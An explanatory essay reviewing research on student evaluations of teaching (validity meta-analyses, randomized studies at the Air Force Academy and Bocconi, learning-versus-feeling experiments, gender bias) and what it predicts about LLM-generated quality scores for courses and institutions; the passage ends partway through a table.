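# What research on student teaching evaluations predicts about AI-generated institutional quality scores

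## What are student evaluations of teaching and AI-generated quality scores?

A student evaluation of teaching (SET) is a questionnaire in which students rate a course or its teacher, usually in the last weeks of term. Universities average the answers into a score for each class, and many use that score to help decide pay and promotion. An AI quality score is a number, grade or pass/fail verdict on a course, department or whole institution, produced wholly or largely by an AI model. The model is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and can score documents against written criteria. Universities have used student ratings for a century, and thousands of studies have examined them, whereas LLM scores are only a few years old. How well the research on student ratings helps predict the behaviour of LLM scores depends on how each kind of score is produced.

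### From questionnaire to class average

Linse (2017) defines student ratings, also called "course evaluations" or "student ratings of instruction", as surveys that a college gives directly to its enrolled students under controlled conditions. *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) describes the usual procedure. Before final grades come out, students rate their agreement with statements about the course and the instructor (clarity, enthusiasm, fairness and so on), often on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The university averages each item across respondents, and commonly averages the items too. Someone then compares the class mean with the department or university mean.

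A lecturer who scores 4.1 in a department that averages 4.3 is "below average", though nobody has said how large a gap should count. The KU Center for Teaching Excellence complains in *It's time to change the way we evaluate teaching* that many universities decide the teaching side of a promotion case by whether a single number is above or below the department mean. Committees get little help interpreting this number. SERC's *Current Sources of Evidence* (2025) covers twelve American institutions, all of which ran an end-of-term survey, with between 7 and 34 items. Ten of the twelve gave no guidance on how to interpret the results.

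Some places are more careful. The engineering college at Texas A&M University, which Chamberland, Carlisle and colleagues (2025) describe in *Teaching at Scale*, first puts every question on a common scale:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-\min_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the class's score on question $i$, $\min_i$ and $\max_i$ are the lowest and highest values for that question, and $n$ is the number of questions. The college also shows how an instructor compares with others teaching similar courses, since a 4.0 in a class of 100 can fall in the top quarter for classes of that size even when the college average is 4.3. But these calculations can't add information that the answers lack. Across 1,032 course sections, one underlying dimension accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in average scores on the college's six chosen questions. Students seem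 to answer questions about organisation, feedback and teaching methods mostly from one general impression.

### How ratings came to carry decisions

According to Kulik (2001), in *Student Ratings*, the first forms appeared at the University of Washington in the 1920s, and researchers at Purdue University published the first studies soon after. Early developers wanted to tell teachers how students saw them. They warned that it would be "a serious misuse" to take the results as "an ultimate measure of merit", according to an article by the psychologist Wolfgang Stroebe quoted in Xpress Magazine's *The movement to reform student evaluations of teaching in higher education*. Kulik writes, however, that colleges set up rating systems from the start both to help teachers improve and to help administrators monitor them.

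More colleges came to use student ratings, and they used them for more decisions. In the surveys by Peter Seldin that Kulik cites, 29 per cent of American colleges used student ratings to evaluate teaching in 1973, 68 per cent in 1983 and 86 per cent in 1993. By 2001 Kulik's university consulted them in hiring, annual reviews, tenure decisions, accreditation reviews, teaching awards and the assignment of teachers to courses. A later survey of deans at 410 liberal arts colleges, reported by Inside Higher Ed, found that 88.1 per cent "always used" student ratings to evaluate teaching in 2000 and 94.2 per cent in 2010. The figure for classroom visits also rose, from 40.3 to 60.4 per cent, while the figure for student exam performance, which might seem more relevant, fell from 5 to 2.2 per cent. Universities are still working out how to evaluate teaching. Northeastern University's *TRACE AD HOC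 Final Report 2026* (2026) describes a committee's survey of the university's academic leaders on how they assess teaching for merit pay, tenure and promotion.

In the United Kingdom, student opinion also came to be used to assess whole institutions as well as single classes. The National Student Survey (NSS) has asked final-year undergraduates about their entire degree course every year since 2005. The Office for Students, England's university regulator, explains in *The National Student Survey* (2020) that the results feed into a public website for applicants, newspaper league tables, and the Teaching Excellence Framework (TEF), a government scheme that gave universities Gold, Silver or Bronze awards. The regulator conceded that people had used the survey "somewhat outside" its original remit, as a barometer of general student experience.

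The stakes rose in June 2026, when the regulator published its decisions on a new TEF in *Consultation outcomes* (2026). Assessments will draw on the NSS, continuation rates and completion rates, and poor performers face three-year caps on student numbers, according to Times Higher Education's *OfS green-lights three-year student caps for TEF poor performers*. Some respondents objected that the NSS is a weak basis for rating student experience. According to Advance HE, a body that advises universities, the regulator accepted that the survey records perceptions but still defended its importance.

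### How an AI quality score comes about

The clearest example comes from research assessment. The Research Excellence Framework (REF) is the UK's periodic national review of university research, and its results influence public funding. Each submission includes a department's description of its own research environment, and expert panels grade the environment on a scale of up to four stars. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?*, Kousha, Thelwall and Gadd (2025) tested whether an LLM could do this grading.

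Kousha and colleagues took 1,872 statements from the 2021 round, converted them to plain text, and removed headings, footnotes and page numbers. They left out the separate tables on doctorates and research income, and also the university-wide statement that the panels had seen, so ChatGPT 4o-mini, a small and cheap model, had less information than the human assessors. They gave the model each statement with a prompt that followed the official grading guidelines almost word for word. The prompt also told it to act as a very strict academic expert, because in earlier experiments the model had tended to give four stars too freely. Since the same model can give the same text different marks on different occasions, they ran every statement five times and took the mean.

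Their experiment only made a comparison with the panels' grades and did not affect funding. In an operational system, the scores lead to a decision. The Free Press Journal's *New NAAC Accreditation System To Focus On AI-Driven Assessment & Online Verification* reports that India's accreditation council has announced a scheme in which AI and crowdsourced validation replace visits by academic reviewers, and a university that scores under 50 per cent goes unaccredited. Most current proposals are more modest. Learn & Work Ecosystem Library's *AI-Assisted Accreditation* (2026) calls the practice an emerging concept and describes tools that help human reviewers work through large volumes of paperwork.

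Student evaluations of teaching have the same structure as AI-generated quality scores. The form sets the criteria, students judge the teaching against them, the class mean combines their ratings, and the department's mean often serves as the pass mark. The two procedures differ mainly in who judges and what information the judge sees.

### Four kinds of AI score, by input

Some AI scores start from student comments. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, mapped 421 studies in which software analysed what students had written about teaching. In 300 of them the task was sentiment analysis, which in its basic form labels each comment as positive or negative, so that the labels can be counted to give a score. At the Texas A&M college, the LLM only summarises the comments, while the numbers still come from students' tick-box answers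 and people make the judgement. Both approaches still depend on what students think of the teaching, and Eicher and da Silva point out that language processing does not remove the limits of the underlying ratings. Kulik reports that when researchers in 1980 hand-coded written comments onto the six-point scale that the students had also used for their ratings, the two sets of scores correlated at .93 for the instructor and .94 for the course (1 would be perfect agreement). A model that reads comments well should therefore produce something very like the old SET score.

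Some AI-generated scores are based on recorded lessons or course materials instead of students' opinions. In *I Code or AI Code*, Fong, Xiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 read transcripts of 87 recorded observations from Hong Kong kindergartens and score them from 1 to 7 using a standard framework that trained observers use. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 LLMs rate transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of experts and with how much the teachers' pupils had learned. Neither study covers universities, and a transcript omits much that an observer sees. Other studies use LLMs to score documents from university courses. *Evaluating 21st-Century Competencies in Postsecondary Curricula with Large Language Models* (2026) prompts the model to act as a curriculum analyst and give one score per skill, with no explanation.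 In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), the model takes on various evaluator roles and applies a scoring rubric to syllabuses. Both measure what a course covers rather than how well anyone teaches it.

The REF statements belong to another kind, documents that an institution writes about itself. Accreditation reports are the usual example in teaching. Human readers already struggled with evidence written by the institution being assessed. Kousha and colleagues recall that panel members in the 2014 REF found it hard to separate "quality in research environment from quality in writing about it".

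The fourth kind of input is administrative data, such as applications, staffing, finances and completion rates. It is the oldest of the four and needs no language model. In *Zen and the art of risk assessment*, Griffiths and Halford used machine learning to look for data that would predict the outcomes of official quality reviews of English universities, so that reviewers could start with the universities likely to have problems. The best model used three indicators, and its ability to predict was "extremely limited". Real systems can combine several kinds of input.

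### The vocabulary of faults

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. A teaching score is valid if classes with better teaching get higher scores. To test this, researchers compare the score with an outside measure, called a criterion, such as a final exam that every section of a course takes. No criterion is perfect. Kulik cites the philosopher Michael Scriven's example of a teacher who gets excellent exam results by pushing students so hard that they abandon their other courses.

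Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurement gives the same score, whether or not the score is valid. If a class rates its teacher 4.2 in May and 4.2 again in June, the rating is reliable, even if students were rating the teacher's humor instead of the teaching. Averaging the five runs in the REF experiment makes the scores more reliable in this sense. But if the model overrates a department because its submission is well written, the average will contain the same error.

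Bias is a systematic difference in scores that is not caused by a difference in quality. If two instructors teach equally well but the one with a foreign accent averages 0.3 points lower year after year, the gap is bias, even though it is reliable.

Gaming is raising a score without raising the quality it stands for, as when a lecturer marks generously in the fortnight before the questionnaire. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure tends to become less informative once people gain by raising it. If every lecturer in a department marks generously, all the average ratings go up and the promotion committee can no longer tell from them who teaches well. The same thing happens without cheating when teachers sincerely work on whatever the form covers and neglect the rest. Hardy and Kim make the corresponding point about AI in education, where developers can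 optimise a convenient proxy, such as what users prefer, without improving what pupils learn.

### When a fault carries over

Both kinds of score exist because quality is hard to observe and a substitute is cheap. Uttl and colleagues report that defenders of student ratings cite low cost and convenience among their reasons. The Learn & Work Ecosystem Library lists cost and scale among the forces behind AI-assisted accreditation. AI scoring could also save reviewers considerable time. In an earlier REF round, main panel members spent a median of 167 hours each assessing impact case studies alone, according to a count cited by Kousha and colleagues.

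Being a cheap proxy is a thin thing to have in common, though. A thermometer and a fuel gauge are both proxies, and a stuck float in the one is no reason to distrust the other. What would justify an inference from student ratings to AI scores is a shared cause. A crude equation helps to say this exactly:

$$S = aQ + bX + \varepsilon$$

$S$ is the score, $Q$ is quality, $X$ is something other than quality that affects the score (such as the grade students expect), $b$ measures that effect, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. Student ratings have a fault when $b$ is not zero for some $X$. Research on student ratings is evidence about $b$ in an AI score only if $X$ can affect that score through the same mechanism.

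An AI score inherits a fault when the route is intact and $X$ weighs about as much against quality, in the ratio $b/a$, as it did in the student ratings. It amplifies the fault when the ratio grows, and dampens it when the ratio shrinks, down to zero if something cuts the route altogether. (Since nobody has a perfect measure of $Q$, the ratio is an aid to thought more than a quantity to compute.)

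The effect of generous marking on an AI-generated score depends on what the AI reads. If generous marking puts students in a good mood, the mood will colour their comments and bias any score an AI draws from them. A score drawn from lesson transcripts avoids this bias because it doesn't rely on students' opinions of the teacher. Student comments can also carry prejudice against women. The Texas A&M college replaces every instructor's name with a neutral placeholder before the LLM reads anything, which makes it harder for the model to add its own prejudice to the students'. But as Chamberland and colleagues acknowledge, this doesn't remove prejudice already in the comments.

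Gaming fits the same scheme if $X$ stands for whatever people do to raise the score. The cause is then the reward for a high score, which exists for student ratings and for any AI score with consequences. The methods will differ, since a lecturer can mark more leniently and a university can rewrite its self-description.

Student and LLM ratings can show the same fault for different reasons. Students' answers to different questions move together, as the Texas A&M figures show. Hardy and Kim found that LLMs' ratings of distinct aspects of a lesson also moved together, more than experts' ratings did. In students the cause may be general satisfaction with the course, while Hardy and Kim suspect that the models share a rough notion of "good teaching" picked up from similar training text. If both explanations are right, the two faults are unrelated, and there is no reason to expect that a remedy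 that works on students, such as a better-worded form, would also work on the models.

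## Do students learn more from highly rated teachers?

If student ratings measure teaching, students of highly rated teachers should learn more. Ordinary university records aren't enough to test this, because teachers set different exams, some mark harder than others, and strong students may choose the teachers with the best reputations. Researchers therefore turned to multisection studies, in which several teachers take parallel sections of one course and all the students sit the same exam.

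In the ideal study that Uttl and colleagues describe, the college assigns students to sections at random, each section has its own teacher, and all students fill in the same questionnaire before the final exam. The researcher then correlates the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores. Colleges rarely assign students at random, so more careful researchers predict each student's exam score from earlier grades or test scores, then calculate how far above or below the predictions each section scored on average. Either way, the unit of analysis is the section, so a study of 300 students in ten sections has ten data points.

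### Cohen's .43

In 1981 Peter Cohen published the first meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of multisection studies. Across 68 of them, the average correlation between a section's rating of its instructor and its exam performance was .43. Ratings of the instructor's skill correlated slightly more strongly with exam performance, at .50. Cohen concluded that "students do a pretty good job of distinguishing among teachers" by how much they have learned.

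A correlation of .43 is useful but not impressive. It means that ratings account for about 18 per cent of the variation in sections' exam results. If ratings and results both follow a bell curve, then of two randomly chosen teachers of the same course, the one with the higher rating will also have the better exam average about 64 times in 100. In 1989 Kenneth Feldman reanalysed Cohen's set of studies, separating 31 aspects of teaching, and found a correlation of .57 between exam results and ratings of teachers' preparation and organisation. Reviews and handbooks for new lecturers repeated Cohen's result for decades. In 2007 the psychologist Herbert Marsh, a leading defender of ratings, wrote that multisection studies supported their validity perhaps more than any other research did.

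### What ten sections can show

Cohen gave every study equal weight, although more than a third of them had ten sections or fewer. With $n$ sections, a correlation is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level only if its size exceeds

$$r_{\min}=\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^{2}+n-2}}$$

where $t$ is about 2.31 for ten sections and 1.98 for 100. That works out at .63 for ten sections and .20 for 100. For five sections, the size of several studies in the pool, it is .88. A small study can only get a significant result by getting an enormous one.

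Suppose that ratings and learning are unrelated, and that 200 research teams each study ten sections. By chance, about five teams will find a significant positive correlation, and those five correlations will average about .71. If journals publish those five along with ten of the other results, which average roughly zero, the published mean will be .24. If every team had studied 100 sections, the same selection would have produced a mean of only .08.

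The example assumes that journals prefer positive results. A preference for significant results of either sign would exaggerate individual findings without changing the average, and researchers have published some large negative correlations, including −.94 from eight sections of a macroeconomics course. Still, the pattern in the real studies looks much like the example. Studies of five sections found correlations of .89 and .92, and a study of eight found .91. Uttl and colleagues call figures like these impossibly high, and they seem right, since neither a questionnaire nor an exam average is precise enough for the two to match so closely except by luck.

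Uttl and colleagues were the first to plot the correlations against the number of sections in each study, and they found that larger studies reported smaller correlations. Cohen's reviewers had raised this concern, but Cohen had dismissed it. Cohen's 1981 article didn't list the individual studies' results, so Uttl and colleagues took them from a microfilm of Cohen's doctoral dissertation and counted the sections in the original reports. Dennis Clayson had come close to noticing the pattern in a 2009 meta-analysis, where the simple average correlation was .33 and the average weighted by study size was only .13. But Clayson attributed the variation to differences between subjects and teachers. The .13 is also unreliable, because Clayson had entered what remained of Cohen's meta-analysis as a single study with 35 sections.

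### From .43 to about .1

Uttl and colleagues then ran their own search and found 97 multisection studies, 40 of them with ten sections or fewer. They pooled these in the ordinary way and applied four corrections for small-study effects. The first adds imaginary studies to balance those that seem to be missing. The second keeps only studies with at least 30 sections, and the third keeps only the largest tenth of studies. The fourth fits a trend line and extrapolates to a study of perfect precision. The table gives the results for overall ratings of the instructor, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets where reported.

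| Studies | Ordinary pooling | Missing studies added | 30 or more sections | Largest tenth | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 97 | .23 (.16 to .31) | .12 | .10 | .08 | .12 (.03 to .21) |
| The 34 that control for prior ability | .16 (−.02 to .32) | −.01 | .08 | −.03 | −.06 (−.17 to .07) |
| All, without two extreme outliers | .25 (.18 to .31) | .13 | .10 | .08 | .11 (.02 to .20) |
| Controlled, without the two outliers | .20 (.06 to .34) | .04 | .08 | −.03 | −.05 (−.17 to .07) |

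Their title declares that ratings and learning "are not related", which is stronger than the first row allows. The extrapolated estimate for all 97 studies is .12, and its interval excludes zero. Even Cohen's own studies, corrected in the same way, still give .27, with an interval from .10 to .42. (Feldman's .57 for preparation and organisation did collapse, to .05.)

Uttl and colleagues base their conclusion on the 34 studies that control for prior ability, with good reason. A section that happens to get stronger students may do better in the exam and also enjoy the course more, which would create a correlation even if the teacher had no effect. But 34 studies leave a lot of room for error. One of the four corrections gives an estimate of .08 rather than one near zero, and the standard test for lopsided small-study results is significant in this group only when the two outliers are removed.

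There are also few large studies, and three of the five largest come from Bruce Weinberg and Masanori Hashimoto's 2007 paper on economics courses. The correlations in those three were .04, −.26 and −.09, and in the other two they were .21 and .29. Any estimate that relies on large studies therefore depends heavily on one paper.

The meta-analysis shows that the estimate of .43 was much too high. It isn't precise enough to distinguish a true correlation of zero from one of .1, but the difference hardly matters to a promotion committee, because even at .12, the higher-rated of two teachers has the better exam average only about 54 times in 100.

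### Judging calculus teachers by the next course

All these studies measure learning by the final exam. But a teacher can raise exam scores by drilling the likely questions, and the students may remember little a year later. Two groups of economists found records that let them study follow-on performance, meaning how a teacher's students do in later courses that build on the first.

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) uses the records of 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. Few studies of university teaching are as well controlled. The registrar assigns students to sections of core courses at random, so they can't choose their teachers. All sections of introductory calculus have the same syllabus and exam. Each teacher marks one exam question for every section, so a lenient marker can't favour a particular class. All students must then take further mathematics,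 physics and engineering courses that depend on calculus, again in randomly assigned sections.

Carrell and West estimated each calculus teacher's value added, meaning how much better the teacher's students did than expected from their backgrounds, both in calculus and in the later courses. Teachers differed modestly on both measures. A teacher one standard deviation above average on either measure raised scores in those courses by about 5 per cent of a standard deviation. But the teachers who were good at raising calculus scores were mostly not the ones who were good at raising later scores.

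Highly rated teachers tended to have students who did well in calculus but poorly in later courses. Carrell and West ranked teachers by students' ratings of how effectively they helped them learn. This ranking correlated at .36 with value added in calculus and at −.31 with value added in the follow-on courses. Ratings of how much students had learned showed the same pattern. A teacher whose career average on that question was one point higher had calculus value added .59 of a standard deviation higher and follow-on value added .47 of a standard deviation lower. The teacher who came last for follow-on performance ranked sixth in student ratings.

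Carrell and West can only guess at the reason. Students of teachers with more than three years' experience did worse on the calculus exam than students of newer teachers, but better in later courses. All the teachers see the exam in advance, so newer ones may stick to the tested material while experienced ones cover a wider range. Carrell and West also mention that students who did badly in calculus may have worked harder afterwards to repair their grades.

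The negative sign is less certain, because the ratings cover only calculus teachers and each teacher's value added is small and noisily estimated. Carrell and West report a rank correlation of −.68 between teachers' value added in calculus and in later courses, but the covariance in their underlying model implies a correlation of only about −.15, which they can't distinguish from zero. Their study is strong evidence that ratings fail to identify the teachers whose students do well later, but weaker evidence that ratings favor teachers whose students do badly later.

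### Bocconi, effort and the weather

The second study makes the negative sign more believable because its setting was very different. *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors* (Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari, 2011) followed 1,206 students who entered Bocconi University in Milan in 1998 to study management, economics or law. Bocconi assigned them at random to a class in each compulsory course, and classes in the same course shared a syllabus and exam questions. Unlike at the academy, teachers marked their own students' papers, though a coordinator looked for large discrepancies.

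Braga and colleagues measured the effectiveness of the teacher in each of 230 classes by the students' grades in their other compulsory courses from that term onwards. They adjusted for class size, the mix of students, lecture times and the room. Moving from the least to the most effective teacher of a course raised those grades by 23 per cent of a standard deviation on average, worth roughly 14 euros a month in starting pay.

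More effective teachers got lower ratings. Braga and colleagues calculate that a teacher one standard deviation more effective was rated about half a standard deviation lower on overall quality, enough to move a teacher from the median to the 31st percentile. Good results in the teacher's own course, however, came with higher ratings.

The estimate of half a standard deviation is hard to reconcile with another result from the same analysis. Effectiveness explained only about 2 per cent of the variation in ratings that the other factors left unexplained, which suggests a correlation nearer −.14. The negative relationship is statistically significant but probably weaker than the headline figure suggests.

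Braga and colleagues also offer a theory of why students would mark down teachers who do them good. They split teaching into real teaching, which pays off only if the student works, and teaching to the test, which gives everyone about the same grade for little effort. A student's grade $x$ and satisfaction $U$ are then

$$x=\mu\,h(e)+(1-\mu)\,\bar{x},\qquad U=x-\frac{e^{2}}{2\eta}$$

Here $\mu$ is the share of real teaching, $e$ is the student's effort, $h(e)$ is the grade that effort earns under real teaching, $\bar{x}$ is the grade any student gets from drilling, and $\eta$ is ability, which makes effort less painful. Once students have chosen how hard to work, more real teaching changes their satisfaction at the rate $h(e)-\bar{x}$. This is positive for able students who work hard. Weaker students get a better grade from drilling than from any amount of work they would tolerate, so real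 teaching makes the course more tiring and lowers their grade. If students rate teachers by how satisfied they are, weaker students will give lower ratings to teachers who do more real teaching.

The theory predicts that the negative relation will fade in classes with many able students. In the quarter of classes with the most high scorers on the entrance test, the coefficient on effectiveness shrank from −.50 to −.14. But in the half of classes with the most high scorers it was −.54, so the relation doesn't fade gradually as the share of high scorers rises.

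To check that ratings reflect student satisfaction, Braga and colleagues matched the questionnaires with the weather on the day students filled them in. On rainy days the rating of overall teaching quality was about 0.9 lower on a scale from 0 to 10, roughly the standard deviation of ratings across classes. Ratings also rose with temperature. Students filled in the form before the lecture started, so a worse lecture that day can't explain the difference. However, ratings were higher on foggy days, and the comparison probably rests on a limited number of days, since Bocconi usually hands out the forms in the last week of term. Still, rain on the day of the questionnaire has no bearing on the quality of a term's teaching, so accurate ratings would not vary with it.

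### Learning and the feeling of learning

Students in both studies seem to have misjudged how much they were learning. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this directly in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, with 149 students in two introductory physics courses at Harvard. In the twelfth week they split each course at random between two rooms. For a class on static equilibrium, students in one room heard a polished lecture. Students in the other got the same handouts and slides, but tried each problem in small groups before the instructor showed them the solution. For the next class, on fluids, the two rooms swapped methods. After each class the students rated how much they felt they had learned, then took a 12-question test written by someone who had not seen the teaching materials.

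Students scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 standard deviations lower. They also rated the lecturer's teaching more highly and were more eager to have all their physics taught through lectures.

Interviews with 17 of the students suggest why. Fifteen found the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture, and 14 described frustration or confusion. Deslauriers and colleagues argue that the struggle helped students learn, but students took it as a sign that they weren't learning. A smooth explanation is easy to follow, and people easily mistake following an argument for being able to produce it. Students who already knew more physics judged their own learning somewhat more accurately.

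In further interviews, Deslauriers and colleagues asked students what they understood by "The instructor was effective at teaching", a statement like those on most rating forms. Students thought it mainly meant clear explanations, good organisation and a smooth flow. Some could imagine calling a teacher highly effective after a class where they had learned little, for instance because they were too tired to pay attention.

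However, that study covered only two classes in one week, whereas course ratings cover a term, and students' feelings about active teaching can change. Deslauriers said in an article from Harvard University (2019) that overall course evaluations had gone up in all the Harvard courses the group had converted to active learning. In a later course, the instructor spent 20 minutes near the start explaining that struggle can feel like failure, and by the end of term more than 65 per cent of students reported a better opinion of active learning.

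A close replication reversed the result on students' feelings of learning. Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues (2024), in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, ran a similar crossover trial with 146 second-year medical students, on hypertension and on reading electrocardiograms. The students again learned more in the active session, by .27 of a standard deviation, but this time they also felt they had learned more, by .56. They had already encountered team-based learning in their first year, and they discussed each question for only a minute or two before the instructor explained the answer, so they may have struggled less. In ordinary courses, as in the Harvard study, students feel they learn less with active teaching, but the gap is fairly small. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* reports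 that 67.5 per cent of students in classes with a lot of group work felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77 per cent in classes with little.

Students' feeling of learning therefore responds to other things, such as how smooth the class was and what they are used to. Depending on these, it may be higher when students learn more or when they learn less.

### The case for ratings

Defenders of ratings are right that class averages are reliable, even though individual students disagree a good deal. If the ratings of any two students in a class correlate at only .20, the standard formula for averages gives the mean of 25 students' ratings a reliability of $25(.20)/(1+24(.20))$, or .86. A department can therefore find out quite precisely what a class thought of a lecturer, provided the class isn't tiny.

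Ratings also give useful information about how clear and organised teaching is. At Bocconi, ratings of overall teaching quality correlated at .89 with ratings of lecture clarity, and the Harvard interviews point to clarity and organisation too. Students are well placed to notice when a lecturer is inaudible, badly prepared or behind the syllabus. The physics experiment shows that clarity isn't the same as learning, but few people would defend a muddled course.

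*Robust support for new student (SEEQ-S) and teacher (TEEQ-S) teaching effectiveness instruments* (Marsh, Knoester and colleagues, 2026) examined how far students and teachers agree on 15 separate aspects of teaching, and how ratings relate to student growth. Such agreement is evidence that students are describing something real in the classroom, since the teacher sees it too. But the study covers secondary schools, where pupils spend far longer with a teacher than most undergraduates do. A teacher and a class can also agree that lessons are well organised without knowing how much anyone will remember.

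Recent work on university ratings has mostly moved towards a more modest claim. The University of Toronto's *2025 Renewed Validation Study Final Report* (2025) says that course evaluations measure the learning experiences students report, not teaching quality or effectiveness. A university committee took the same position in April 2026 in *Student Perceptions of Learning Experience (SPLE)*, partly because it considers questions about a teacher's competence more open to bias. *Evaluating the Validity of the Student Perspectives of Teaching Survey*, a study of 649 undergraduates, argues against reducing the answers to a single number because doing so may compromise validity. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025), in *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*, agree with Uttl and colleagues, but their study is observational, a weaker design than random assignment.

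The claim that ratings report students' experience is much easier to defend than the claim that they measure learning. But if ratings only report experience, a lecturer's below-average score is no evidence that the students learned less, though many promotion committees treat it as such.

A better objection to the critics is that exams are also a poor measure of teaching. At the Air Force Academy, students' results on the calculus exam and in later courses ranked teachers differently, so at least one of these measures is a bad guide to who teaches well. Exam marks also don't cover everything a teacher does for students. Carrell and West cite work by Florian Hoffmann and Philip Oreopoulos, who found that professors' ratings affected whether students dropped a course and whether they took more of the subject afterwards.

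Exam averages are also a very noisy measure of teachers. Carrell and West estimate that lasting differences between calculus teachers account for only about 4 per cent of the variation in average exam scores between sections of 20 students, after allowing for the students' backgrounds. The rest depends on the particular section and the students in it. Even a rating that captured those lasting differences perfectly would correlate at only about .2 with the section averages, because the maximum correlation is the square root of .04. A multisection study could therefore find a correlation of .1 even if ratings tracked teachers' real contributions fairly well.

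This is probably the defenders' best argument, but it has limits. The 4 per cent estimate is very uncertain, and the ceiling is higher if ratings also reflect what went well in a particular section that term. Noise can shrink a correlation towards zero, but it gives no reason to expect a negative one, and both studies that randomly assigned students found a negative relation between ratings and later results. The ceiling applies to any score checked against exam averages, whether it comes from students or a language model. A few dozen sections are too few to tell whether a weak correlation comes from a bad score or a noisy exam.

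## What besides teaching changes student ratings?

If ratings mostly reflect how students experienced a course, anything that changes that experience, or how students report it, can change the rating. Kreitzer and Sweet-Cushman (2021), in *Evaluating Student Evaluations of Teaching*, reviewed about a hundred articles on such influences and separated measurement bias from equity bias. Measurement bias comes from features of a course or its students that are unrelated to teaching quality, such as class size, meeting time or whether the course is compulsory. Equity bias comes from the teacher's personal characteristics, such as gender, race or accent.

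A department can adjust for class size by comparing a 300-student lecture with others of that size. A penalty for an accent is harder to adjust for, because it lowers the teacher's ratings in every class but not their colleagues' ratings. But measurement bias can also harm a group. If large introductory courses get low ratings and a department assigns most of them to women, women will score lower even if no student cares about the teacher's gender.

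### Why a raw gap proves little

Suppose a university finds that its male lecturers average 0.1 points more than its female lecturers. If the score is again $S=aQ+bX+\varepsilon$, plus an amount $g$ that students give a man for being a man, then apart from chance the gap between the averages is

$$\bar S_m-\bar S_w=a(\bar Q_m-\bar Q_w)+b(\bar X_m-\bar X_w)+g$$

Here $a(\bar Q_m-\bar Q_w)$ is the part due to better teaching, $b(\bar X_m-\bar X_w)$ is the part due to circumstances such as subject and class size, and only $g$ is due to prejudice. The university sees the total but not the separate parts.

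A gap of zero between men's and women's average ratings is no more informative, because the averages also depend on which subjects they teach. For example, engineering students might give men 3.9 and women 3.8 on average, while humanities students give men 4.4 and women 4.3. If 80 per cent of the men teach engineering and 80 per cent of the women teach humanities, the men average 4.0 and the women 4.2, even though women are rated lower in both faculties.

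MacNell, Driscoll and Hunt (2014), in *What's in a Name*, point out that men hold more of the senior posts and more of the posts in science and engineering, while women more often teach introductory courses, and that these differences all affect ratings. Boring, Ottoboni and Stark argue that researchers should ask whether a woman would get higher ratings if she were not a woman. To answer that, researchers have to hold the teaching constant or assign students at random.

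### One teacher under two names

MacNell and colleagues held the teaching constant. In a five-week online course at a public university in North Carolina, the professor randomly divided 72 students into six discussion groups. A male and a female assistant each took two groups, one under their own name and one under the other assistant's. Students communicated with them only by email and on discussion boards. The assistants marked work at the same times of day and used the same rubric. At the end of the course, the 43 students in these four groups rated their assistant on a five-point scale.

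The average rating was 4.24 under the man's name and 3.70 under the woman's. One of the largest gaps was for promptness, 4.35 against 3.55, though the assistants had returned everyone's work at the same time. The assistant's actual gender made no significant difference to the ratings.

The study by MacNell and colleagues has an excellent design but a tiny sample, and the overall difference it found was significant only at a 10 per cent threshold instead of the usual 5. *Small samples, unreasonable generalizations, and outliers* (Uttl and Violo, 2021) showed that the result depends heavily on three students who gave their assistant the lowest mark on all or nearly all of the questions. All three believed their assistant was a woman. Without them, the gap shrinks from 0.54 points to about 0.13, and no single question shows a significant difference.

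But it isn't obvious that the three angry students should be left out. If prejudice works by making a few students furious, leaving them out removes its effect from the data. If the three were scattered at random among the 43 students, the chance that all of them would land in the groups with a woman's name is $\binom{20}{3}/\binom{43}{3}$, or about 9 in 100. That is suggestive but well short of proof. The study also had only two teachers, and a later one that Uttl and Violo criticise in *Gender bias in student evaluation of teaching or a mirage?* (2021) had a single teaching assistant.

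Later experiments of this type have had mixed results. *‘Sorting’ Out Gender Discrimination and Disadvantage* (Ayllón, Lefgren and colleagues, 2025) cites two that disguised online teachers' gender and found no bias against women. Two Italian experiments did find bias, according to Dolan (2025), in *Students rate identical lectures differently based on professor’s gender, researchers find*. In one, 95 philosophy students and recent graduates read lecture excerpts under invented names. The men rated an excerpt as clearer and more competent when it had a man's name on it, while the women's ratings hardly differed. In the other, 92 people heard actors read the excerpts, and both men and women favoured male lecturers. The recordings are a less clean test of gender bias than the names, because two actors' voices differ in more than gender.

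### Random assignment in ordinary classrooms

Most teaching is very different from text on a screen. For ordinary classrooms, the best evidence comes from universities where students can't choose their teachers.

*Student Evaluations of Teaching (Mostly) Do Not Measure Teaching Effectiveness* uses the records of first-year students at a French university who all took the same six compulsory courses. In each course, a male professor lectured to about 900 students, who also met in sections of 10 to 24 under various instructors. Students signed up for sections in blocks of three and couldn't pick individual instructors, so the assignment was close to random. Male students gave male instructors higher ratings, yet the students of male instructors did, if anything, slightly worse in the common final exam. In the paper's reanalysis of the North Carolina data, female students, rather than male students,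 tended to favour the assistant they believed was a man. But that study had only 43 students, split by their own sex and the assistant's name, so a few people could have produced the pattern.

Another study, *Gender Bias in Teaching Evaluations* (Mengel, Sauermann and Zölitz, 2018), analysed 19,952 evaluations from the business and economics school at Maastricht University in the Netherlands. The school randomly assigns the students on each course to sections of at most 15. The table shows how much higher or lower students rated female instructors than male instructors, as a percentage of a standard deviation.

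| Teachers and courses | Male students | Female students |
|---|---|---|
| All | −20.7 | −7.6 |
| Courses without mathematics | about −17 | about −4 (not significant) |
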